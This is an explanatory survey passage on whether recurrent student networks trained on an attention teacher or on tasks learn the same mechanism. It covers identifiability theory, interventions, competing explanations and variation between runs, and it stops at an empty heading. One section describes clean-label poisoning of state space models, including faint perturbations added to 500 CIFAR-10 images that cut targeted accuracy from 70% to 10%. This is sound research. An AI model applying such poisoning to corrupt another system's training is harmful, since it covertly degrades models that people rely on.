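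The LSTM did about as badly as the GRU. One LSTM layer can come arbitrarily close to the teacher, so the LSTM failed because training did not find suitable weights. The cause of the GRU's failure is less certain, because the approximate construction given earlier needs three layers and these students had at most two.

The two networks may have failed in different ways despite their equal losses. Both were trained with the same procedure, which may suit the gated linear student better than the LSTM. Training the LSTM on the teacher's intermediate quantities as well as its outputs could help show whether the problem is the training procedure or a deeper difficulty.

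*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains a student on the hidden quantities of a small image classifier. The student comes from a proof that it can imitate such a classifier, and during training it receives the teacher's correct earlier values at each step. This makes the training problem convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior solution. Even so, the best solution need not contain the teacher's parameters.

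The LRU results indicate that multiplication is important. Adding a gate before the LRU's state, as the construction suggests, made it much better at imitating attention. Replacing the gates with small feedforward networks that had the same number of parameters made it much worse. A feedforward network can approximate the product of two numbers within a limited range, but a gate multiplies them directly.

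In the main student, each unit has its own λ and no connection to the other units' states. A version with dense connections between all units did about as well, so the student does not need this restriction to learn attention. The restriction does make the result easier to check, because in a dense network a researcher would have to work out the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix to find out what the state keeps and what it loses.

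### Checking students that are not polynomials

The comparison of standard layers used only loss, and the full sequence of checks would not have worked on most of them. LSTMs and GRUs, for example, use sigmoid and tanh functions, which are not polynomials, and their gates depend on the input.

| Check | Gated linear student | LSTM or GRU student |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting unused units | Exact if the weights are zero | Exact if the outgoing weights are zero |
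| Reading off what the state keeps | λ is a fixed number for each unit | The gates vary, so researchers can only record them on sample inputs |
| Recovering keys, values and queries by regression | Possible | Possible on sample inputs, but the relation may not be linear |
| Comparing coefficients | Covers inputs of every size | Unavailable, because there is no finite list of coefficients |
| Merging gate rows | Follows from algebra | Generally unavailable, because nonlinear functions come between the factors |

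Losing the comparison of coefficients is the most serious, because it is the only check that covers inputs of every size. Researchers can partly replace it, covering many cases but never all, by testing the student on larger inputs and longer sequences and by comparing how the student and teacher respond to small changes in the input.

The later experiment closest to the original test is in *Learning in the Recurrent State* by Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024). They trained their networks on a regression task instead of a teacher's outputs, but had an explicit construction to check the result against. In a 2026 version, they trained linear recurrent networks from random starting weights and compared them with the construction on prediction error, sensitivity to changes in the input, loss on inputs of different scales, and the weights themselves. The networks matched the construction on all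 four, with results averaged over five runs.

Tian and colleagues could compare weights directly because their layer already contains the predicted structure. For inputs and targets with f entries, the layer has on the order of f² parameters, compared with f⁴ for the gated linear student, so far fewer parameter settings can compute the same function. However, a layer built around the expected answer gives weaker evidence that training would find that answer in a more general network.

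Sensitivities can also expose a wrong mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish brain circuit with known wiring, in which one population of neurons takes its input from another. The study then computed how strongly each population's activity in the fitted models responds to small changes in the others. A model free to use any connections had largely missed the true input and relied on feedback within the receiving population. A second model, given information about which connections exist but not their strengths, recovered the correct signs and relative strengths.

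### Changing the state

An intervention on the student's state tests whether the student uses the quantities that a regression recovers. The researcher changes the state partway through a sequence, lets the student continue, and compares the result with what the teacher's mechanism predicts.

In the one-dimensional network from the worked example, for instance, the memory unit holds 30 after the inputs 1 and 2. In a separate run with the single input 3, the memory unit holds 54 and the query unit holds 3, so the output is 162. If the researcher replaces the 54 with the 30 from the first run, the output should become 30 × 3 = 90. A student that had memorised input-output pairs, or kept the relevant information elsewhere, would give a different answer.

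Zucchet and colleagues did not need this test for their main student, because the outcome of every such swap can be read from its weights. The test would be much more useful for an LSTM, whose weights are harder to interpret.

In larger networks, a quantity is rarely stored in a single unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps change the output as they would under the proposed mechanism.

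Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this method to GRUs and LSTMs that had learned to produce as many response symbols as they had seen example symbols. In an LSTM with 20 units, the activity of two units visibly followed the count. But when they copied both units' values from one run to another, the network behaved as if it had the copied count in only 39.9% of trials. Swapping rotated combinations of units worked much better.

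Choosing the directions that vary most is no more reliable. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) found that in networks optimised to remember with little activity, these directions were not the ones that most influenced the output.

Interventions can also succeed without showing which program a model implements. On one version of the counting task, Grant and colleagues allowed any invertible linear transformation of a GRU's state instead of only rotations. The swaps then worked more than 95% of the time for two different programs, one that counts up and then down and one that keeps two separate counts. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a linear transformation can convert one description into the other.

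The attention test has the same difficulty, because any invertible linear transformation of the teacher's memory has to count as a match. In the gated linear student, λ at least separates the memory units from the query units. An LSTM has no fixed division between them, so a flexible transformation could mix the two.

Some changes to the teacher's memory have no counterpart in the student. For d = 4, the teacher stores 16 numbers, but they all derive from the ten running totals of products of two input entries, and the student stores only ten numbers. Changing only one entry of S_t usually produces a memory that no input sequence could create. Swapping the whole memory between two runs avoids this problem.

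Interventions on recurrent networks can be very precise when the right directions are known. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), edits to part of a GRU's encoding of a letter sequence changed the output as predicted with near-perfect accuracy.

Interventions can also show that a model does the relevant computation outside its recurrent state. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) compared architectures on a task in which the model sees pairs of items and later must supply the partner of one of them. Mamba was nearly as accurate as the Transformer, but it matched the pairs through its short convolutions, which combine neighbouring inputs before they reach the state, rather than through its state space layer. Zucchet and colleagues left the convolution out when they worked out how Mamba could implement attention. If a Mamba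 student did part of the computation in the convolution, a search for the teacher's memory in the student's recurrent state could miss that part.

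## When matching outputs determines what happens inside

Control engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained recurrent networks. They wanted to find the equations governing a machine they couldn't open, using only the signals they sent in and the outputs they recorded. Kalman (1963) showed that for linear systems such recordings determine only the part of the system that inputs can influence (controllable) and that affects the output (observable).

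### Linear systems

A linear recurrent network computes

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t,  y_t = C h_t

where A, B and C are matrices and the state starts at zero. If the input is a single 1 followed by zeros, the outputs are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. This sequence is the impulse response. The output for any other input is a sum of scaled and delayed copies of it, so two networks with the same impulse response agree on every input.

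Now multiply the state by any invertible matrix T. The new state follows equations of the same form, with TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹ in place of A, B and C. Each term of its impulse response is

(CT⁻¹)(TAT⁻¹)^k(TB) = CA^kB

because every T⁻¹ cancels the T next to it. Outputs therefore cannot distinguish the two networks. Kalman proved that no other freedom remains if the network is minimal, meaning that no network with a smaller state has the same impulse response. According to the same theorem, which *Identification of linear dynamical systems and machine learning* (2020) summarises, a network is minimal exactly when it is both controllable and observable.

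One network has two units, with λ = 1 and λ = 0.5. Both receive the input, and the output is their sum. The impulse response is 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, and so on towards 1. A second network has two units that hold the sum and the difference of the first network's units. Each keeps 0.75 of its old value and adds 0.25 of the other's. The input enters only the first unit, with weight 2, and the output is that unit alone. The impulse response is the same, but in this network only the sum of its own two units keeps a running total.

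Both networks have the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, which no change of coordinates can alter. Sun and Wang (2025) therefore study how well eigenvalues can be estimated from noisy recordings, in *Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm*. They prove that the error falls at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n)), where T is here the length of the recording and n the size of the state. With ten state entries, halving this bound on the error takes about a million times as much data. A researcher who has the student's weights can avoid the problem by computing the eigenvalues from A.

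### How many terms fix a system

If the state has n entries, each term of the impulse response after the first n is a weighted sum of the n terms before it, with the same weights every time. For a minimal network with one input and one output, the first 2n terms supply enough equations to find the n weights, which then determine all later terms.

For the two-unit network, the weights a and b must satisfy

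1.25 = 1.5a + 2b,  1.125 = 1.25a + 1.5b

The solution is a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, which correctly gives 1.0625 as the next term. Three terms would not have been enough to determine the weights, because a = 0.5 and b = 0.25 also continue 2, 1.5 to 1.25. With those weights, the fourth term is 1 instead of 1.125, and the response eventually fades to zero.

Engineers arrange the terms in a Hankel matrix, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one term. If the matrix is large enough, its rank equals n. *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) gives a short proof that if the rank is finite, a match on the observed terms extends to all later ones. Noisy data usually give the matrix full rank, as *Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-adaptive Identification* (2025) points out, so the engineer has to decide which small components to treat as zero.

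### Why a large student can fit short sequences and fail on long ones

The count of 2n terms holds only if the student's state is no larger than the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is a single unit that keeps a running total, and every training sequence has three inputs. A student with four units can hold the last four inputs in a queue, with an output weight of 1 on each of the first three places and w on the fourth. The fourth place is still empty after three inputs, so w has no effect on the training loss. On the input 1, 1, 1, 1, the teacher outputs 4, while the student outputs 3 if w = 0 and −97 if w = −100.

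With w = 0 the student computes a sum over a sliding window instead of a running total, but the two give the same outputs on every sequence of three inputs. *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that a student with more state entries than the training length k can match any linear teacher on all sequences of length k and still miss the next term of the impulse response by any amount. More training sequences of the same length do not help, because the expected loss depends only on the first k terms.

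The 100-unit student of Zucchet and colleagues was large enough to fail in this way. It could have replaced one memory unit with 32 units with distinct λ values between 0 and 1. Training sequences had 32 steps, so an input could be 0 to 31 steps old. Suitable output gate weights would make the combined memory of an input exactly 1 at those 32 delays but different from 1 at every later delay. Such weights exist because the 32 delays give 32 equations in 32 unknowns. With nine ordinary memory units and four query units, this arrangement needs only 45 units. Training is unlikely to find such finely balanced weights, but only the measured λ values rule them out.

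### Which solution gradient descent chooses

Despite this freedom, large students often match their teachers on longer sequences. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues explain why for networks with one input, one output and a symmetric matrix A. They call a network balanced if B and C contain the same numbers. Their result applies when the teacher is balanced, the student starts balanced, and k is more than twice the size of the teacher's state. A student that reaches zero loss under these conditions matches the teacher at every length, however many units the student has. The proof assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

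B and C play symmetric roles in the loss, so training preserves the balance. After a rotation that makes A diagonal, each diagonal entry λ contributes to the impulse response with a weight that is a squared number, so it cannot be negative. If the weights sum to 1, they form a probability distribution over the λ values, and the terms of the impulse response are the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on.

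In the running-total example, all these averages are 1. A balanced student that fits sequences of three inputs has an average λ of 1 and an average λ² of 1. The variance is therefore 1 − 1² = 0, so every unit that contributes has λ = 1. The queue is impossible because it would need negative weights or an asymmetric A. For a teacher with n state entries, a theorem on recovering distributions from their averages replaces the variance argument.

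Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also prove that small random starting weights usually become nearly balanced early in training. In their experiments, a 40-unit student trained on a five-unit teacher extrapolated well when the training length was above 10, but not when it was below 10. The threshold stayed at twice the teacher's size when they used the Adam optimiser, an unbalanced teacher and an unrestricted A. When they trained a 100-unit GRU on the outputs of a ten-unit GRU, the threshold rose to about four times the teacher's size, which the theory does not explain.

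The theorem requires a loss of exactly zero. A companion result covers small losses, but for a five-unit teacher, its proof requires a loss of around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, up to a constant factor, to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 over the first 21 terms. This bound is too strict to provide a guarantee for a real training run. It is also much stricter than necessary, since the trained students extrapolated at far larger losses.

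### Correct examples that make the student worse

*The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) returns to this setting with a finite training set. It proves that adding an example can ruin a student's extrapolation even when the teacher supplied the label. Security researchers call this clean-label poisoning.

In their theorem, the student has d units with adjustable λ values, and its input and output weights are all fixed at 1. The teacher has an impulse response of d, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The student matches this response when one λ is 1 and the rest are 0. The training sequences have an odd length of at least seven.

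Suppose the length is seven and the student has eight units. The first training example is a 1 followed by six zeros. Its label is 1, so the sixth powers of the student's λ values have to add up to 1. During training on this example alone, each λ changes at a rate proportional to its own fifth power, so a λ twice as large as another grows 32 times as fast. One unit's λ reaches 1 while the others stay near 0, and the student generalises.

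The second example has its 1 in the next-to-last position and a label of 1, which requires the λ values to add up to 1. The solution with a single λ of 1 already satisfies this, but the example also adds the same constant to the rate of change of every λ. The λ values now rise together, and none gets far ahead of the rest. Setting two λ values to about 0.891 and the other six to about −0.130 also fits both examples, but a student with those values would give an input from twelve steps earlier a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.

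To prove that training can end in a bad solution, Slutzky and colleagues identify reference paths that lead to one when training uses both examples, then choose starting weights close to the start of such a path. From these weights, training on the first example alone still produces a student that generalises, but training on both follows the reference path to the bad solution. The difficult step is to show that training stays close to the path as it passes near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat and progress slows. They show this by comparing the motion near each saddle point with a linear approximation.

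The error the theorem guarantees is small, about 0.001 against a correct value of 1 with eight units and a length of seven. The experiments give stronger evidence. The errors below are averaged over four runs and scaled so that a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

| Student | Without the special sequences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| As in the theorem | 0.00127 | 0.0501 |
| Several sequences, all weights trained | 0.194 | 16.62 |
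| Followed by a nonlinear network | 0.00164 | 0.0545 |

An error of 0.05 in the first row is worse than it looks, because it is measured relative to the largest term of the teacher's response, which is d, while the terms that represent memory are all 1. With eight units, an error of 0.05 would be 0.4 on a term that should be 1.

Slutzky and colleagues also tested S4 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where no teacher network exists. They added correctly labeled images whose noise was too faint for people to notice and concentrated at the end of the pixel sequence. Adding 500 such images to 45,000 ordinary ones reduced accuracy on ten targeted test images from 70% to 10%.

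These results count against the common explanation that large students generalise because training finds the simplest solution that fits the data. If it did, adding an example that this solution already fits would not change the outcome.

The risk to a teacher-student test depends on the amount of data. In the theorem, two sequences leave most of the impulse response undetermined. Seven linearly independent sequences would fix its first seven terms, and because this student is balanced, the argument from averages would then rule out the bad solution at zero loss. Zucchet and colleagues used far more than seven sequences, so this kind of poisoning is unlikely to affect their result. It matters more for a student with a small or carefully selected training set. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only starting weights near zero, in a region that may be very small, while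 practitioners often start state space models differently.

### Nonlinear networks

Nonlinear units remove most of the freedom to change coordinates. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag (1993) study continuous-time networks in which each unit applies a nonlinear function σ to a weighted sum. They prove that, apart from exceptional cases, two such networks that respond identically to every input have the same number of units and the same weights. The networks can differ only in the order of their units and, if σ is odd (σ(−x) = −σ(x)), by reversing the sign of all weights into and out of a unit.

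A single unit without feedback shows why. Suppose it computes c σ(bx), with σ = tanh. Its slope at zero is cb, and its third derivative there is proportional to cb³. The ratio of the two is proportional to b², so the outputs determine b up to its sign, and the slope then gives c. If σ were linear, the outputs would determine only the product cb, so the settings b = 1, c = 2 and b = 2, c = 1 would be equivalent. With tanh, these settings give different outputs at x = 1, 1.52 and 0.96.

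In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag extend the theorem to networks that work step by step, such as

h_t = σ(A h_(t−1) + B x_t),  y_t = C h_t

Both networks must meet the following conditions:

- The function σ is smooth and odd, has a non-zero slope at zero, flattens out for large inputs and has infinitely many non-zero derivatives at zero. The last condition excludes polynomials. The function tanh meets all of them.
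- Every unit has a non-zero weight from some input and a non-zero weight to some output.
- No two units have the same input weights, or input weights that differ only in sign.
- The matrices A and B form a controllable pair, as in a linear system.

The proof starts from the output after one step, C σ(Bx). No weighted sum of units can reproduce the response of a unit whose input weights differ from all of theirs by more than a sign. So if two networks' outputs match, each unit in one must have the same input weights, up to sign, as a unit in the other. This fixes the number of units as well as B and C, and the outputs at later steps then fix A. A network of ten units has about 3.7 billion equivalent versions, whereas a linear network has infinitely many.

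Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the last three conditions with probability one. But the theorem does not cover overparametrised students that match the teacher exactly. It requires equal numbers of units, so every exact solution available to a larger student breaks one of the conditions. The student might contain duplicate units, for example by computing 2 tanh(x) as 0.5 tanh(x) + 1.5 tanh(x), or units that never affect the output.

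Removing a student's surplus units can make the theory apply to it again. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag allow any starting state and weaken the condition on outputs so that a unit may influence the output through other units. Once a researcher deletes the units that have no direct or indirect influence on the output and merges the duplicates, a student that meets the conditions and computes exactly the teacher's function must have the teacher's weights, except that its units may be in a different order or have flipped signs.

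The theorem does not cover the attention experiment, where the student and teacher have different designs. The student's gates are also polynomials, which leave many more ways to change the weights without changing the function. Each architecture needs its own analysis. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Phuong and Lampert study feedforward networks of rectified linear units whose layers never get wider from input to output. They construct networks for which reordering units and rescaling their weights are the only changes that preserve the function.

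### Several explanations of one network

Even knowing every weight in a network may not settle which mechanism it uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to test possible explanations exhaustively by two methods.

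The first method looks for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then counted the ways to assign logical operations to each circuit's units that were consistent with the units' activity, and found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit.

The second method starts from a candidate algorithm and swaps activity between runs to find units that carry its intermediate quantities. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

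When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The problem also appeared in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Anyone who claims that a student implements its teacher should therefore run the same tests on rival mechanisms. This applies to recurrent networks too, since Grant and colleagues fitted two counting programs to one GRU.

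One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it correctly predicts how the student will behave and how to change its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues accept this as a reasonable position. Such an explanation is enough for someone who wants to know whether the student will work on longer sequences, but it doesn't show that the student has learned attention rather than another procedure with the same outputs.

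A second reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations. Many of the 85 circuits leave out units that are active in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to account for the whole network and justify anything it omits. Zucchet and colleagues came close to this standard in their analysis of the gated linear student, where they accounted for every unit and gate row they kept. Choosing the simplest explanation is less promising, because simplicity did not single out one candidate in the XOR experiments, and one extra unit is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm.

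XOR is also unusually easy to match, since it has only four input combinations. The number of explanations fell as Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more logical functions at once, although the decline stopped at about four. A student that has to reproduce continuous outputs for millions of different sequences is much more tightly constrained. The XOR counts are therefore a poor estimate of how many mechanisms would fit such a student, but this does not show that only one would.

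*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. It cites studies in which the algorithm remained fairly stable while the components that carried it out changed. On this view, many of the 159 fits to the XOR network are less troubling, because they place the same algorithm in different units. The two algorithms still conflict, and to resolve such conflicts the paper proposes interventions for which the rival accounts make different predictions, including about which later quantities should stay unchanged.

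## Networks trained on a task instead of a teacher's outputs

Training on a task penalises a network only for wrong answers, whereas training on a teacher's outputs penalises any difference from the teacher on the training data. A network trained on a task may therefore learn another method that works equally well, even if it could solve the task by attention.

To find out which method a recurrent network has learned, researchers can train it on a task for which they already know what an attention layer learns, then compare what the two learned. Zucchet and colleagues did this with two tasks, and the network learned the attention layer's method on only one of them.

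### In-context linear regression

In the first task, each sequence is a small linear regression problem. The network receives 12 examples, each pairing a three-entry vector x_t with y_t = W* x_t, where W* is a random 3×3 matrix. It then receives a thirteenth x, with zeros in place of y, and has to predict the missing y. Because W* is different for every sequence, the network has to infer it from the examples while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

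One way to estimate W* is to start from a guess of W = 0 and take a single step of gradient descent on the squared error over the 12 examples. The estimate after that step is η Σ y_t x_t^T, where η sets the size of the step, and the prediction is

ŷ = η ( Σ y_t x_t^T ) x_13

This is linear self-attention with the y_t as values, the x_t as keys and x_13 as the query. The thirteenth input has zeros for y, so it adds nothing to the memory. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues showed that linear attention layers learn this step when trained on such problems, and Mahankali and colleagues proved that a single layer can't do better.

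Substituting y_t = W* x_t shows how large the step should be:

ŷ = η W* ( Σ x_t x_t^T ) x_13

The prediction would be exact if η Σ x_t x_t^T were the identity matrix. The sum averages 12 times the identity, which suggests a step size of η = 1/12. But the sum varies from sequence to sequence, and a slightly smaller step size reduces the resulting errors. For the inputs in this experiment, the best value is η = 1/(12 + 3 − 0.2), or about 0.0676.

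The trained network had a loss of 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for one optimal gradient step. Always answering zero gives a loss of 0.5, and exact regression gives zero because three independent examples are enough to determine W*. The network therefore fell short of a perfect solution by almost the same amount as the attention layer.

Zucchet and colleagues also compared coefficients, as they had with the attention teacher. For a single input, one gradient step makes the first output η y_1 (x_1² + x_2² + x_3²), where the subscripts now number the entries of the vectors. Three coefficients should therefore be 0.0676 and the rest zero. The three coefficients averaged 0.0681, 0.0682 and 0.0682 over four training runs, and the others together were about 5% of the size of these three. The match is much looser than the 0.04% in the teacher-student experiment, but the main terms agree to within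 1%.

The network also needs about as many units as the low-rank formula predicts. The attention layer for this task has matrices of rank 3, so the formula gives 3 × (3 + 1) = 12 units, nine for the products of y and x entries and three for the query. When Zucchet and colleagues varied the network's size, its loss fell to the level of one gradient step at around 12 units. Imitating a full-rank attention layer with six inputs would take 27 units.

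However, the network's design left it few alternatives. Its output gate multiplies two quantities, and one of them has to depend on the thirteenth input, which leaves only one for the memory. A second gradient step would require multiplying Σ y_t x_t^T by Σ x_t x_t^T and then by the query, a product of three factors, but the gate multiplies only two. The result is therefore good evidence about what this network computes, but weak evidence that recurrent networks in general tend to learn attention.

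Zucchet and colleagues also trained LSTMs, GRUs and LRUs on the same linear problems and tested them on matrices W* with twice the variance used in training. With enough parameters, these nonlinear networks did better than one step of gradient descent. The GRU did best, although its design is the furthest from attention and it had been poor at imitating an attention teacher. But among the LRU variants, those closer to attention tended to do better.

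Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear networks use a more sophisticated method, but do not identify it. For example, the networks might correct their estimate after each example, as DeltaNet does. This requires multiplying the state by the input during the state update, which the gated linear network cannot do.

### Associative recall

In the second task, the network receives eight pairs of items, followed by the first item of one pair, and has to output that item's partner. There are eight possible first items and eight possible partners, and each appears in only one pair per sequence. The network scores every possible partner, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer.

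An attention layer can solve this by using the first items as keys and queries and the partners as values. Its memory is then a table with a 1 for each pair it has seen, and the query selects the right column. According to the low-rank formula, a gated network needs 8 × (8 + 1) = 72 units to do the same.

The network with input and output gates found a solution that needs only nine:

1. Its weights give each first item a different code number.
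2. Each partner has its own memory unit with λ = 1. When a pair appears, the input gate puts the first item's code number into its partner's unit and nothing into the others.
3. One further unit, with λ = 0, holds the code number of the current first item.
4. The output gate subtracts each stored number from the current one and squares the difference. The readout makes the result negative, so the correct partner scores zero and all the others score less.

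Suppose that cat, dog and owl have the codes 1, 2 and 3, and the pairs are cat–blue, dog–green and owl–red. The units for red, blue and green then hold 3, 1 and 2. If the next input is "dog", the scores are −1, −1 and 0, so the answer is green.

This method fails if a partner appears twice. After cat–blue, dog–blue and owl–red, the unit for blue holds 1 + 2 = 3 and the unit for green still holds 0. If the next input is "cat", green scores −1 while blue and red score −4, so the network wrongly answers green. The attention layer would answer blue. No training sequence repeats a partner, so this difference doesn't affect the training loss.

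Zucchet and colleagues also trained the variant with a side gate. Its solution was closer to attention, since all the remaining units had λ = 1 and the same weights produced the keys and the queries. But each pair also left an unwanted negative entry in the memory, as large as the correct one, though this did not affect which partner scored highest. The paper's main text describes the solution to associative recall as similar to attention, but the appendix shows that this is only roughly true of the side-gated network and not true of the other network.

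Regression constrains a network more than recall does. It requires exact numbers for continuously varying inputs, so an error in almost any part of the function increases the loss. Recall involves only 64 possible pairs, and the network just has to rank the right partner first, which many different functions can do.

### Sequences generated by a known rule

A network may also learn a different rule from the one that generated its training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained Transformers to continue sequences in which each number is a fixed combination of earlier ones, modulo 127. One rule adds the last three numbers:

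q_t = q_(t−1) + q_(t−2) + q_(t−3)

Subtracting the same equation for the previous step gives a shortcut that needs only two earlier numbers:

q_t = 2q_(t−1) − q_(t−4)

For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3 continues with 6, 11 and 20. The shortcut computes 20 as 2 × 11 − 2, but it cannot produce 6 because that would require a number before the 1, so only the first prediction distinguishes the shortcut from the original rule.

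Chen and colleagues compared rules whose shortcuts become usable after different delays. When the delay was short, the Transformers readily learned the shortcut and struggled to learn the original rule. With intermediate delays they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later, and with the longest delays they learned the original rule directly. Giving the first prediction 40 times as much weight in the loss suppressed the shortcut, but the Transformers then took longer to generalise on later predictions.

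### Tasks defined by an automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of nodes (usually called states), each of which has an output. Each input symbol moves the machine to its next node. In the streaming parity task, the machine reads zeros and ones and outputs 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd. Two nodes are enough, one for even and one for odd. A one moves the machine to the other node, and a zero leaves it where it is. Every task that a finite automaton can perform has a unique smallest automaton, which researchers can compare with what a network has learned.

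van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all sequences of up to ten symbols. It went on to solve sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. To find out how, they extracted an automaton from the network at each stage of training. They made a node for the network's state after each sequence, drew arrows to show where the next symbol led, and treated nearly identical states as one node.

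The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate node for every training sequence, so the network had memorised its answers. When the training loss reached zero, nodes began to merge. Once every arrow led back to an existing node, the automaton was complete, and the network's error dropped simultaneously for sequences of every length.

Nodes merge because the network's output changes smoothly with its state. The sequences 11 and 0000 both contain an even number of ones, so they need the same output now and after any continuation. Suppose the network already gives the right output for one of them. Moving the other's state closer to the first's also moves its output closer to the right answer. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss by pulling the two states together.

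From a simplified model of two nearby states, van Rossem and Saxe derived a rough condition for merging:

C < N · G^(n−m)

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences that lead to the states. G is the factor, less than 1, by which the untrained network shrinks the distance between states at each step, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. More data and longer sequences make merging easier. Smaller starting weights also make it easier by reducing G, as long as m is greater than n.

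The experiments showed the sharp threshold this condition implies. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network fitted its training data but had only chance accuracy (50%) on sequences of 100 symbols. Past the threshold, accuracy jumped to 100%. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour with tanh units and with randomly generated automata of up to seven nodes.

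The trained network's automaton had many more than two nodes, partly because the states for short sequences often failed to merge. A standard algorithm that combines nodes if they give the same outputs for any later inputs reduced it to the two-node automaton. Like the comparison of coefficients for the gated linear student, this check covers inputs of every length. But it treats states as identical when they differ by less than 1% of their typical spread, and small differences could in principle grow over a long sequence. The test on 10,000 symbols makes that unlikely here.

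Merging is harder to interpret in a Transformer, which has no recurrent state that could lead back to an earlier node. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer Transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and found no clear merging in its hidden activity. The number of distinct states in its attention patterns rose and then fell, much as in the recurrent network. They saw a weaker rise and fall in the values but not in the keys. It remains unclear whether merging is how the Transformer learned to generalise.

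### How much solutions vary between runs

Two networks can learn parity with different surplus nodes and still compute the same function. On other tasks, separate runs produce networks that behave differently outside the training range. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one, the network must reproduce an interval: it receives two pulses, Ready and Set, 20 to 50 steps apart, and must produce a Go pulse the same number of steps after Set.

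One network used the same path through its state space for both intervals. Ready started a countdown, and Set moved it back to an earlier point. If Set came too late, the countdown ran out and the network produced Go without Set. Another network used separate paths for the two intervals, and its state went round in a loop if Set never came. Both networks had learned the training intervals, and the difference between them became obvious only with longer intervals.

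Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a small diagram of how pulses move it between regions of its state space. Four types of diagram accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. The most common type among GRUs did not appear in any of the 400 plain recurrent networks, but other types appeared in every architecture.

Some tasks allow much less varied solutions. When Turner and colleagues trained networks to add up one of two input streams, with a cue indicating which, the networks differed only in degree. They conjecture that a task allows fewer solutions if it requires an informative output at every step. If so, the attention teacher, which supplies a target at each of the 32 steps, would also allow fewer solutions than regression and recall, where only the final answer counts.

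*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* studies an extreme case in which the task amounts to a single equation. Linear networks have to reproduce a number after a delay, with no constraint on their output at any other time. A network can hold the number in one persistent pattern of activity, or pass it along a chain of units that amplifies it just before the output is required. The chain needs less activity but larger weights. Gradient descent from small initial weights produces the persistent pattern.

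Agreement between training runs may reflect the training method more than the task. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, ten at each of four scales of starting weights. On every task, all 40 learned essentially the same solution. Qian and Pehlevan then trained more networks with a penalty on activity that could be used to predict an earlier network's activity by linear regression.

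In one task, the network had to remember the direction of the last pulse on each of three channels. The standard networks had a stable resting point for each of the eight possible memories. The first network trained with the penalty had no such points and stored its memory in oscillations. Networks trained with the penalty were usually somewhat less accurate under the training conditions, but some did better than the standard networks when the input was very noisy. The tasks therefore had solutions that did not appear in 40 ordinary runs.

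Repeated runs can also separate the stable parts of a solution from the variable ones. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every run, fast-reacting units dominated the fastest rhythm. But how much the two fastest rhythms shared units varied widely across runs, with correlations between their activity patterns ranging from 0.46 to 0.92. Their most detailed account of switching between these two rhythms comes from one run, which they chose for its large overlap, so it may not apply to runs with little overlap.

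Language models vary in similar ways. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small Transformer with 144 attention heads. On a task of working out which of two people receives something, all ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set the researchers found had five heads.

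### What a single run can establish

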